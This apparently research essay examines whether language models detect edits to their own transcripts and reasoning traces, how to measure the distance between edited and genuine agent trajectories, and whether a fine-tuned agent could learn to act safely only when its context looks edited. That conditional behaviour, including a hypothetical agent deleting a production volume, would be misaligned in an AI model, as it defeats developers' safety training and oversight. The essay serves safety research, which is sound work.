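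When the question didn't mention insertion, most scores fell to around chance. Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench was the clear exception, at 77.3%. On the simulated tasks, all four models scored between 45% and 50%. The models may have treated the labels on the text as correct unless the question raised the possibility of insertion.

Opus 4.6 also tended to deny having written SWE-bench runs regardless of who wrote them, including most of its own successful ones. Because "not me" was the correct answer for every misaligned transcript, the same tendency there would have looked like an ability to recognize transcripts it hadn't written.

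### Success and hidden tags

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify a SWE-bench run as their own if it had solved the task. When Gemini was shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

This success bias can produce above-chance accuracy even if the model can't recognize its own runs. Suppose a model solves 70% of its tasks, the other models solve 50%, and it claims every successful run as its own and rejects every failed one. It would be right about 70% of its own runs and 50% of the others', for a balanced accuracy of 60%. If its own runs failed more often than the others', its balanced accuracy would be below 50%. An editor who turns a failed run into a successful one may therefore make the agent more likely to claim it. Models in the tests on standalone text similarly tended to claim the better answer.

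Inspect, the framework that ran the evaluations, also left a clue. It stored an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message, and when the researchers reloaded the saved runs, one code path turned this identifier into a tag of encoded text at the end of the message. The tag didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but it was sent to the model. Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that it hadn't written the messages.

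When the researchers stripped the tags from chat transcripts, the rate at which Opus attributed authorship changed by 24 percentage points. On SWE-bench it changed by 8.5 points in the other direction, but with 47 runs per condition, that is only four runs. A team that edits trajectories therefore has to inspect the raw requests to the model as well as the readable transcript.

### One replaced turn in 198 conversations

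In the SWE-bench and Petri tests, each model's own runs differed from other models' runs in length, success and choice of tools as well as authorship. A further test by Wang and colleagues gave 14 models identical material. They took 198 conversations from two public datasets and either left a chosen assistant turn alone or replaced it with text from another source. Counting all the variations, each model judged 2,772 items. For each item, it rated from 0 to 100 how likely the chosen turn was to have a different source from the other assistant turns.

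Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.76, Opus 4.5 0.75 and GPT-5.2 0.66. These values exclude replacements from a different conversation, which are very easy to spot. Detection depended little on which model had written the replacement.

None of the tested models had written the original turns, so the test measures how well a model can spot a turn that doesn't match the others, which any careful reader could attempt, not whether it can recognise its own work. In one conversation, the assistant's turns were short and casual until a long, bulleted answer by GPT-4o mini appeared. Claude Sonnet 4 rated that turn 85 because of the change in style, while GPT-4o mini rated its own insertion 10.

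GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below 0.5, so they usually rated the replacements less suspicious than the originals. A likely reason is that the replacements came from chat models and read more like these models' own replies than the original turns did.

Paraphrasing a replacement, or having one model imitate another, did not hide it. Several models gave these versions slightly higher ratings than ordinary replacements. This seems to contradict the preference benchmark, where imitation nearly eliminated detection. But the imitators in the benchmark copied real answers by the tested model, while those in the 198 conversations copied some other model's style, so there was no reason to expect a match with the surrounding turns. To make an inserted step blend in, an editor needs examples from the agent that produced the rest of the run.

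The models also had to mark which sentences in the chosen turn came from elsewhere. Scores on this task are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of marked sentences that were foreign) with recall (the share of foreign sentences that the model marked). Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.55. This looks like a failure to locate the edit, but every sentence in a replaced turn was foreign, so the right answer was to mark them all. Claude Sonnet 4 marked one sentence out of 13 in GPT-4o mini's bulleted answer. Its precision was 1 and its recall 1/13, so F1 was

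2 × 1 × (1/13) / (1 + 1/13) = 0.14

A model scores well if it marks everything, but poorly if it finds the right turn and marks only the most telling sentence. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could find a replaced step in a long trajectory.

When the models only had to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever raised a real suspicion. In one item, the researchers had replaced a turn in a painful conversation about Holocaust denial with a passage on a software library. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 when asked, but carried on without comment when told to continue. After the bulleted answer by GPT-4o mini, it adopted the bulleted style. A replaced turn can therefore influence later text even when the model would rate that turn as suspicious if asked.

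### Edits to a reasoning trace

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can edit that reasoning directly in open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B could detect such edits. After the models had solved problems from two sets of difficult exam questions and a mathematics competition, the researchers altered half of the reasoning traces and asked each model whether anyone had modified its reasoning.

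Most results were modestly above chance or indistinguishable from it, even after drastic changes. On the two sets of exam questions, models usually failed to notice that the second half of the reasoning had been deleted, and they were hardly better at noticing that the whole trace had been replaced with another model's. They did best when the inserted text was a fixed sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When it was instead a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. Missed insertions alone can't explain that result, because a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. Replies without a readable verdict may have counted as errors, which could have lowered the score.

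The models scored at chance when they weren't warned that someone might have changed the reasoning. Asking them to watch for changes while they were still reasoning didn't generally help.

The researchers then gave each model another model's reasoning, told it that the reasoning came from another model, and asked whether anyone had altered it. If the models knew what their own reasoning was like, they should have done better when judging their own. On one of the exam sets, no model showed a significant difference, and two models did slightly better on other models' reasoning. Results on the other problems were mostly similar.

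The successful detections fit this result. Qwen noticed one replaced trace because its option letters didn't match those in the question. Kimi found a deleted step because the reasoning considered every option from A to I except H. Another reader could find both inconsistencies. Napa and colleagues also told the models that a single step had changed and asked which one. On one exam set, the models found the rainforest sentence between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time.

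### Reconciling the two studies

The results conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures, because the studies largely tested different models. In the preference benchmark too, the open models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google almost never flagged an ordinary insertion. The high scores came from Claude models, GPT-5.2 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 3 Flash. Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to be better at detecting edited reasoning, but couldn't test this because those models' interfaces don't accept edited reasoning.

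Sample size explains some of the remaining difference. The 95% margin of error around 50% is about 7 percentage points with 200 traces and about 18 with the 30 competition problems. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on altered earlier turns was about 55%, which could easily look like chance in the study of reasoning traces. Its 67.6% on altered reasoning would probably be distinguishable from chance there.

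The tasks also gave the models different things to compare. In the preference benchmark, inserted text could support a choice that the model consistently rejected, and the model was asked about tampering after it had written some text of its own. In the reasoning study, there was often no reason to expect a replacement trace to reach a different conclusion. In the main condition, the model had written nothing before the trace ended, so any contradiction had to be within the trace or between the trace and the problem.

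The open models also saw edits in their real reasoning channel, while the closed models saw invented reasoning in an ordinary reply. That may have made the insertions easier for the closed models to notice, so their scores on altered reasoning can't replace a test that edits their real reasoning channel, which their interfaces don't allow.

Neither study shows that a model has special knowledge of its own writing. Napa and colleagues looked for an advantage on a model's own reasoning and found none. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models are sensitive to style, but those models also did best on the 198 conversations, which they hadn't written, so they may just be good at spotting text that doesn't fit. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have another, equally capable model judge the same text, a comparison the edited-story test also lacked.

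The most recent closed models in these experiments are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The Claude models' scores in the controlled test ranged from 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.80 for Opus 4.6, so these results are a poor guide to what later models can do.

### Comparing the text with an intention

A model could detect an insertion by comparing the text with what it was going to write. Lindsey found that models can sometimes report concepts that researchers inject into their activations, so a model's answers can draw on its internal state as well as the visible text. G. and Lindsey then tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct draws on a stored plan when it reports prefilling.

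They first looked for evidence of a plan by sampling 50 replies to each of the eight open requests from their entropy experiment, such as one to think of a food. The chat model repeated its most common topic much more often than the base model did, so its choice was largely settled by the time it began to write.

The next experiment relied on the keys and values that the model stores for every token in each layer. When the model processes a later token, the keys determine how much attention each earlier token receives, and the values determine what information that earlier token passes on. Overwriting the keys and values stored for the user's request changes what the model can retrieve about that request without changing the visible words.

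G. and Lindsey told the model that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer, examine its answer and give a verdict. They then intervened in two ways:

1. The model answered an open request freely and would normally have reported no prefill. The researchers replaced the stored keys and values for the request with those from a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. The model had written about something else, and it now reported a prefill. This worked for all eight subjects, though for some it depended on when the replacement took effect.
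2. The researchers began the reply to an open request with text about haggis, and the model reported the prefill. They then replaced the stored request with the one about haggis. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement still changed the verdict when the researchers made it after the model had written its answer, just before the model examined that answer. The answer and the activations from writing it were unchanged, so the model must look back at the request when it forms its verdict, instead of relying only on information it stored while writing.

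The first intervention has a simpler explanation than a violated plan. With the stored request about haggis in place, an answer about another food looks like a reply to the wrong question. The second is better evidence for a plan, because the model flagged haggis before the researchers intervened, even though haggis is a good answer to a request for any food. Something beyond the literal request must have made the opening look wrong, plausibly the topic the model would have chosen.

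The comparison doesn't seem to use the surprise signal that affects entropy when a model reads unexpected text. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into the part along the activation directions for surprise and entropy, and the rest. Adding only the first part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore become less certain after an editor's phrase and still not report the phrase, or report a prefill that had barely affected its certainty.

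The stored request can be wrong too. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026), six open reasoning models mistook a topic injected into their activations for the user's real request. When the prompt named the real topic, they often explained away the conflict. So a match between the text and the stored intention doesn't prove that nobody has interfered.

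In these experiments, the model forms its intention anew each time it reads the request rather than remembering it from an earlier session, so it could do the same with a trajectory it has never seen. In the database run, the model would read steps 1 and 2, form an expectation about step 3, and could then compare it with the edited step. If it expected to delete the volume, the read-only query would conflict with its plan even if the editor had imitated its style perfectly. If the editor had also rewritten steps 1 and 2, the model would form its expectation from the editor's text, and the query might fit.

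G. and Lindsey tested short answers to simple requests, where the plan is little more than a choice of topic. In an agent run, each tool output can change the plan, and a harmless change of plan would produce the same kind of mismatch as an edit.

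## Does detectability work as a distance?

Suppose a classifier separates one editor's runs from the agent's own with 90% accuracy, and another editor's with 70%. Concluding that the second editor writes more like the agent treats accuracy as a distance, but accuracy has only some of the properties of a distance.

### Three axioms and a practical requirement

Let d(P, Q) be the distance between two distributions of trajectories. In mathematics, d is a metric if it satisfies three axioms for all distributions P, Q and R:

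1. d(P, Q) is zero if P and Q are equal, and only then.
2. d(P, Q) = d(Q, P).
3. d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R), which is known as the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality lets a developer bound one distance using two others. If safety edits are close to control edits, and control edits are close to the agent's own runs, then the safety edits can't be far from the agent's own runs. Without the inequality, they could be far from those runs even when the other two distances are small.

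Total variation satisfies all three axioms because it sums the absolute differences |P(x) − Q(x)| over all records. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023), a review of 118 methods, lists it among the probability metrics and puts classification-based methods in a separate class.

A developer also needs the distances to rank data sets usefully, with larger values for differences that matter more. No axiom guarantees this, and total variation often fails to do it.

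### Classifiers trained one pair at a time

For the best possible classifier on two equally common classes, 2 × accuracy − 1 equals the total variation distance between the classes. Real classifiers fall short of this accuracy by different amounts for different pairs of data sets.

Suppose a marker, such as a message that opens with "Let me", appears in 50% of the agent's steps, 60% of editor A's and 70% of editor B's, independently at each step. For runs of 50 steps, the best possible accuracy is 76% between the agent and A, 77% between A and B, and 93% between the agent and B. With little training data, classifiers trained separately for each pair might reach only 60% on the first two pairs, where the difference is harder to learn, and 90% on the third. If distance is twice the accuracy minus one, the three distances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The first two would then add up to only half the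 third, which breaks the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality holds trivially if all three accuracies are at least 75%, because every distance is then at least 0.5 and any two add up to at least 1, the maximum distance.

The first axiom, that only identical distributions have zero distance between them, can fail too. The weak neural networks that Bischoff and colleagues trained scored about 50%, no better than chance, on two distributions that differed. Only symmetry is guaranteed, because swapping the labels doesn't change the task.

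The choice of classifier and the amount of training data can both greatly affect accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained several classifiers to identify which of four base models had written a text, where chance is 25%. BERT, an older text model, reached 66.0%, while their usual embedding model reached 87.3%. On the chat-trained versions of the four models, accuracy rose from 40.3% with 10 training samples to 96.3% with the full set. The texts were the same in each comparison, so these differences come from the classifier and its training.

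### One classifier family for every comparison

Research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, has a distance that avoids part of this problem. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, trace it through work by Kifer, Ben-David and their colleagues, who called it the A-distance. It starts from a fixed collection A of regions, where each region is the set of records that some classifier in a chosen family would flag:

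d_A(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all regions a in A

Total variation is the same quantity with every possible region allowed. The A-distance obeys the triangle inequality because all three comparisons use the same regions. For any region a,

|P(a) − R(a)| ≤ |P(a) − Q(a)| + |Q(a) − R(a)| ≤ d_A(P, Q) + d_A(Q, R)

This holds for every a, including the one that gives d_A(P, R). *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives a similar proof and calls the result a pseudometric, which satisfies every axiom except the "only then" part of the first. Two different distributions have a distance of zero if no classifier in the family can tell them apart. For example, a family that looks only at tool calls gives a distance of zero between a run and its paraphrase.

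The choice of family therefore determines which differences count. A richer family detects more of them, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that with a rich enough family the distance becomes total variation. If the family is limited enough to have a finite VC dimension, the distance can be estimated from finite samples. VC dimension measures how many different labellings the family can produce.

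If the family contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, d_A equals 2 × accuracy − 1 for the most accurate classifier in the family. Training a neural network doesn't reliably find that classifier. So even if two developers use the same architecture, and therefore the same family, their measured values can still violate the triangle inequality.

Using one trained classifier for every comparison solves this. Liu and colleagues prove that for a fixed classifier, |accuracy − 1/2| is a maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance. It equals half the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags the two data sets. If the classifier flags 10% of the agent's safe runs, 30% of editor A's and 70% of editor B's, doubling |accuracy − 1/2| gives distances of 0.2 between the agent and A, 0.4 between A and B, and 0.6 between the agent and B, so the first two add up to the third. An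 editor whose runs the classifier also flags 10% of the time would have a distance of zero from the agent, even if those runs differed from the agent's in other ways.

### Saturation in long runs

Even the best possible classifier would rank long trajectories badly, because the same difference in marking rate is easier to detect in a longer run. In the marker example, the best classifier counts the marked steps and compares the count with a cutoff. In 50 steps, the agent averages 25 marked steps and editor A averages 30, both with a standard deviation of about 3.5. A cutoff halfway between them is 0.7 standard deviations from each average, which gives 76% accuracy. In 200 steps, the averages are 100 and 120, but the standard deviation only doubles, to about 7. The halfway cutoff is then 1.4 standard deviations from each average, and accuracy rises to 92%.

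The table adds a third editor, C, and gives the best possible accuracy for telling each editor's runs from the agent's.

| Editor | Steps with the marker | One step | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 76% | 92% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 93% | 99.8% |
| C | 90% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At each step, C's marker rate is twice as far from the agent's as B's is, but on 200-step runs the detection accuracies for B and C differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Total variation has the same problem, because it can't exceed 1.

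Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, describe how fast this happens for n independent samples:

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart, and o(n) is a correction that becomes small relative to n. For editor A, I is about 0.005 per step, so in very long runs every 450 additional steps cut the remaining error by at least a factor of ten. The paper also shows that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation for a single sample. If an editor used the marker in 55% of steps, the per-step distance would be half of A's, and a detector would need about 200 steps instead of 50 to reach 76% accuracy.

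Chakraborty and colleagues welcomed this result because they wanted to show that AI-generated text is detectable even when it closely resembles human writing. But it is a problem for using detectability as a distance, because almost any consistent habit of an editor will eventually push accuracy towards 100%.

Classifier accuracy also saturates on high-dimensional data. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1, one a single bell-shaped distribution and the other a mixture of 20. The mixture's images looked better, but a classifier distinguished both sets from real digits with 100% accuracy. They conclude that accuracy can be "practically useless for evaluation" on such data.

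Sun and colleagues compared ten pairs of chat models, and accuracy at telling the two models apart ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. The error rates still differ, but each pair had 2,000 test replies, so 0.1% is two replies. A few duplicated or mislabelled texts could change which pairs rank highest.

The argument assumes that the evidence keeps accumulating, which is true of a rewritten run but not of a run with one replaced step. Adding 100 unedited steps to such a run adds no evidence of editing and may make the run harder to classify. For cases between these extremes, *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that detection requires more text as the share of indistinguishable passages rises. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves error bounds that depend on the square of the distinguishable share, so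 halving that share quadruples the text needed for the same bound. Higher accuracy on rewritten runs than on single-step edits may therefore reflect the amount of editing more than the editor's skill.

### Detectable changes and changes that matter

Suppose the agent's safe runs in the database example include a cleanup command with the flag --dry-run, which makes the command list what it would delete instead of deleting it. One editor paraphrases every message and leaves the commands unchanged. Another leaves the messages unchanged but drops the flag in 5 of 100 runs, and each of those 5 runs deletes the production volume.

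A classifier will probably identify nearly all the paraphrased runs, though none of their actions have changed. For the second data set, the total variation is 0.05, so the best possible accuracy is 52.5%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation, an accuracy test with 400 test records would miss this difference about three times in four. Ranking by detectability therefore makes the harmless paraphrased data set look much worse than the second one.

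Mansour and colleagues similarly objected that total variation, which they wrote as the l₁ distance, can be large even when a model would transfer well. Their alternative, the discrepancy distance, measures how often two models from a fixed family disagree on each data set, and takes the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of models. A change to the data affects this distance only if it changes how often some pair disagrees.

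For agents, the family would consist of policies that choose an action at each prefix. A paraphrase would add to the discrepancy only if it changed how some of these policies act. But a large language model could learn to react to almost any feature of its prefix, so if the family included every policy it could learn, the discrepancy may be nearly as large as total variation. A more useful family would contain only the policies that training is likely to produce, but these are hard to specify in advance.

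A developer can instead measure the outcome directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond to an increase in a model's error rate, or another chosen risk, and ignore harmless shifts. Their test raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that

risk on new data > risk on old data + tolerance

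In one of their examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes stay far apart. A classifier could tell old data from new about 69% of the time, yet a model that separates the classes well remains accurate.

For the dry-run data, the risk could be the share of runs that delete a production volume. It rises from 0 to 5%, which exceeds a tolerance of one percentage point. Measuring risk this way requires someone to decide which outcomes count as harm and to label them, by running the commands in a sandbox if necessary. It also detects only the harms that person chose to include.

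When labels are missing, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains further classifiers to agree with the deployed classifier on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. If they can disagree often, the original data did little to determine the right answers on the new data. The method is for classifiers, so an agent would need a version that compares choices of action.

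### Shorter units and equal lengths

Scoring single steps avoids saturation. In the marker example, the per-step accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70% whatever the length of the run, so the three editors can still be ranked.

But a single step doesn't show contradictions between steps, such as a remark about a fact that no tool has returned yet. Giving the classifier the prefix too restores this evidence, provided both data sets continue the same prefixes.

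Averaging over steps can also hide an edit. If one step in 50 has been replaced, a classifier that identifies replaced steps with 90% accuracy but is at chance on the rest has an average accuracy of 50.8%. Steps from the same run aren't independent, so the developer has to resample whole runs to calculate the margin of error.

Another remedy is to compare runs at a fixed length. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how length affects detectors of AI-generated text. With the false-alarm rate held near 5%, a detector called Binoculars caught 10.5% of 10-token AI passages and 59.1% of 200-token ones. A cutoff chosen at one length also fails at another. When they applied the 200-token Binoculars cutoff to 10-token passages, it flagged 29.4% of the human ones. A detector based on log-likelihood erred the other way, flagging only 1.0%, because short human passages scored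 lower on average. Choosing a separate cutoff for each length brought the average false-alarm rate back to about 5% for every detector.

Texts of equal length can still differ in ways that affect detection. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia at its cutoff, but 0.8% of those from news articles. The rate could vary as much between trajectories from different kinds of task.

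Which editor looks closer to the agent can also depend on the chosen length. Suppose a fourth editor, D, opens a run in an unusual way, which a classifier recognises with 80% accuracy, but then writes exactly like the agent. D is easier to detect than A at 50 steps (80% against 76%) but harder at 200 (80% against 92%). Both rankings are correct for their length, so a developer needs a reason for choosing a particular length, such as matching the number of steps the agent will see before the decision in question.

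### Log-odds and the density chasm

A third remedy is to replace accuracy with a divergence that has no upper limit. Suppose a classifier is well trained on equal numbers of edited and self-generated records, and gives record x a probability p of being edited. Its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then estimate log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the distribution of edited records and Q is the distribution of the agent's own. The average of these log-odds over edited records estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q).

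In the marker example, this divergence is 0.020 nats per step for editor A, 0.082 for B and 0.368 for C. Over 200 independent steps, it adds up to about 4, 16 and 74 nats, so the values for B and C differ widely even though a classifier detects both editors almost perfectly. The divergence doesn't saturate, but it isn't a true distance because it isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

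The density ratio is also very hard to estimate when the distributions barely overlap. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. It found that a classifier could be almost perfectly accurate yet estimate the ratio poorly, typically once the divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In a simple one-dimensional case with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the true ratio even though the classifier had the right form and only one parameter to learn.

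The reason is the training loss, to which a correctly labelled record adds 0.00005 if its log-odds are 10 and 0.000000002 if they are 20. Both amounts are so close to zero that training barely favors one value over the other, though the two values imply very different divergences. More data helps slowly, because the sample size these estimates need grows exponentially with the divergence. For scale, e²⁰ is about 485 million.

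Rhodes and colleagues solve this by building a chain of intermediate data sets between the two, so that each differs only slightly from the next. They estimate the ratio for each neighbouring pair and multiply the results. For discrete data such as text, they form the intermediate records by taking some parts from one sample and the rest from another. With trajectories, this would join the first steps of one run to the last steps of another, creating impossible observations that a classifier could easily detect.

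Another, more general weakness of the method is that each classifier in the chain trains on two neighbouring data sets but has to score records from the two ends of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that it can cause large errors, and instead trains one classifier to distinguish all the data sets at once.

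Trajectories can be divided more naturally, by step. If both sets come from the same environment, the environment's probabilities cancel, and the log-ratio for a run is the sum of the log-ratios for its steps, each given its prefix. A per-step divergence of 0.368 nats is well below the point where estimates become unreliable. But a bias of just 0.01 nats per step adds up to 2 nats over 200 steps.

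None of this helps if the edited runs contain something the agent would never produce, such as an editing program's tag, because the true divergence is then infinite. The method in *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) still has difficulty when distributions don't overlap. The paper recommends plotting histograms of the estimated log-ratios for both data sets. If the histograms don't overlap, the developer can't trust the size of the estimate.

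### Subtracting the effect of rewording

Control edits show how much of a distance comes from rewording alone, but subtracting that amount can be meaningless when accuracy saturates. If a classifier tells safety edits from the agent's own runs with 99.5% accuracy and control edits with 99%, the half-point difference doesn't show that the safety edits left few traces of their own, because the editor's wording alone had already brought accuracy close to 100%. Comparing safety edits directly with control edits of the agent's safe runs avoids the subtraction. This requires a second round of editing and a check that the control edits left every action unchanged.

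### A model's verdict as a yardstick

Asking the agent which runs it wrote gives a weaker measure than a trained classifier. The result depends heavily on the wording of the question, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on bug-fixing runs. The measure can also be asymmetric, as it was between some pairs of models in Zhu and colleagues' stories.

AUROC corrects for a model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no", but not for biases that depend on the text, such as a habit of claiming the better text as its own. These biases can push AUROC below 0.5, as happened with GPT-4o mini on replaced turns. If 0.5 means zero distance, a lower score would mean a negative distance, which is impossible.

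A verdict can still give a lower bound. Chakraborty and colleagues use the fact that AUROC can't exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which rearranges to

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

Claude Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.80 on replaced turns therefore implies a total variation distance of at least 0.37, before allowing for sampling error. A poor score would not show that the distance is small, because the model may have missed existing differences.

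### Uses that hold up

Rejecting equality doesn't require a distance at all, only a classifier that reliably beats chance, and long runs make this easier.

Using detectability to find artefacts is equally safe, because the developer wants to know which feature reveals the edits and can measure how accuracy changes when that feature is removed. When Sun and colleagues asked four chat models to write without formatting, accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%, so neither formatting nor length could explain most of the original accuracy. If deleting a stray tag from edited trajectories lowered accuracy from 99% to 65%, the tag would have been responsible for most of their detectability.

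Accuracy can also rank editors if the tasks, prefixes, run length, classifier and number of training records all stay fixed. Sun and colleagues used the same procedure for two sizes of Qwen as for GPT-4o and Claude, so their lower accuracy on the Qwen pair is a reasonable sign that those two models write more alike. Ardoin and colleagues' scores for telling a model's summaries from a journalist's don't belong in the same ranking because the texts, classifier and measure were all different.

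The accuracies also need to be well below 100%, and they need to differ by more than the sampling error. Shortening the runs can lower the accuracies if necessary. With 400 independent test records for each editor, the difference between two accuracies of around 60% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so scores of 60% and 65% are too close to rank the editors with confidence. With 1,600 records each, the standard error halves, and the same gap is almost three times as large as the error. Retraining each classifier several times shows how much of the gap comes from the training itself.

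## Could an agent learn to act safely only when the context looks edited?

A developer who fine-tunes an agent on edited trajectories wants it to check before deleting, but the same data may also fit the narrower rule of checking only when the earlier text reads like the editor's. An agent that learned the narrower rule would pass any test built from edited records, but in deployment it could still delete the volume without checking.

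### Two policies with the same loss

Let π_safe be a policy that acts as the editor does after every prefix, and π_old the agent before fine-tuning. The narrow policy combines them:

π_narrow(a | c) = π_safe(a | c) if the prefix c looks edited, and π_old(a | c) otherwise

Fine-tuning computes the loss only on prefixes in the training set. If all of these prefixes look edited, π_safe and π_narrow give every training token the same probability, so their losses are equal. More edited runs can't distinguish the two policies, whether they are added to the training set or held out for evaluation.

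Whether the prefixes look edited depends on where the editor made changes. The table shows who wrote the text that comes before the agent's decisions in the database run.

| Edit | Text before step 3 | Text before later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 replaced and the record cut off | The agent's | No later steps |
| Everything from step 3 rewritten | The agent's | The agent's, then the editor's |
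| Whole run rewritten | The editor's | The editor's |

Replacing only step 3 gives the narrow policy a higher loss than the safe one. The agent wrote the prefix, so π_narrow behaves like π_old and gives the read-only query a probability of 5%, which adds 3.0 to its loss. The same step adds almost nothing to the loss of π_safe. When the whole trajectory is rewritten, only the first step follows unedited text (the task itself), and nothing dangerous happens at that step.

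The editor's lead-in to the tool call can still serve as a cue. Training teaches the agent to write the lead-in after its own text and the query after the lead-in. If the trained agent writes the lead-in 70% of the time and otherwise goes straight to a tool call that deletes the volume, it acts safely only 70% of the time. An interface that suppresses commentary between tool calls would remove the lead-in from every run.

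### A limit on the gap

Total variation limits how much the safe-action rate can differ between edited prefixes and the agent's own. Let P be the distribution of edited prefixes at a risky decision, Q the distribution of the agent's own prefixes there, and s(c) the probability that the agent acts safely after prefix c. Then

gap = ∑ s(c) × (P(c) − Q(c)), summed over all prefixes c

Because s(c) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when s(c) is 1 wherever P(c) exceeds Q(c) and 0 everywhere else. Only the positive differences then remain. P and Q each add up to 1, so the positive differences equal the negative ones in total, and each make up half of the absolute differences. That half is the total variation, so

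gap ≤ TV(P, Q) = 2 × best possible accuracy − 1

If an agent acts safely after 95% of edited prefixes but only 20% of its own, the gap is 0.75. Guessing "edited" whenever the agent acts safely is then right for 95% of the edited prefixes and 80% of the agent's own, which averages 87.5% when both kinds are equally common. The best possible prefix classifier must be at least that accurate.

Conversely, if no classifier could exceed 60% accuracy at telling edited prefixes from the agent's own, the agent's safe-action rates after the two kinds of prefix could differ by at most 20 percentage points. An agent that was safe after 95% of edited prefixes would then be safe after at least 75% of its own. A trained classifier's score can't guarantee this limit, because it is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. The limit is more useful for checking the classifier. If the classifier scores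 60% but the safe-action rate drops by 75 points from edited prefixes to the agent's own, the agent is responding to something the classifier missed.

The bound concerns only the text before the decision, which a single-step edit leaves unchanged. It also covers only one decision. An agent with a 95% chance of acting safely at each risky decision gets through 20 independent ones without an unsafe act in 36% of runs. With a 90% chance, the figure is 12%.

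Q also has to come from the trained agent, because an agent trained on whole rewrites will probably sound more like the editor. Its own prose could then satisfy the narrow rule, and the agent would be safe only while it kept writing that way. A messy error, a long log pasted by a user or a later round of training could change its style.

A large total variation allows a large gap but does not guarantee one. An agent that is safe after every prefix has no gap, even if a classifier can easily detect the editing.

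### When the data favour the narrow rule

If every run in the training set is edited, signs of editing are always present, so they don't help predict the next action. A policy that always acts safely then gets the same loss as one that acts safely only when the context looks edited. Adding unedited runs changes this, but which policy gets the lower loss depends on what the agent does in those runs.

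A developer might add the agent's own successful runs to the training set to preserve its skills, and some of these could contain careless steps that happened to do no harm. Suppose half the risky decisions in the training set follow edited prefixes and are all safe, while the other half follow the agent's own prefixes and are safe 5% of the time. A policy that ignores who wrote the prefix does best by acting safely 52.5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.69 per decision. A policy that distinguishes the two kinds of prefix can reduce this to 0.10, so training favors the narrow rule of acting safely only when the context looks edited. If the agent's own runs show only safe decisions, the narrow rule has the higher loss.

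Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs by imitation call this problem causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a person. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on, since a driver who is already braking often continues. On the road this fails, because the light doesn't come on until the network brakes.

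To test this, the researchers also showed imitation learners the demonstrator's previous action in two control tasks and three Atari games. These learners needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra information lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but led to worse play. The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where information about the car's recent path improved predictions on held-out data. But when the learner drove in the game, the distance covered fell by almost half and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, though collisions varied widely.

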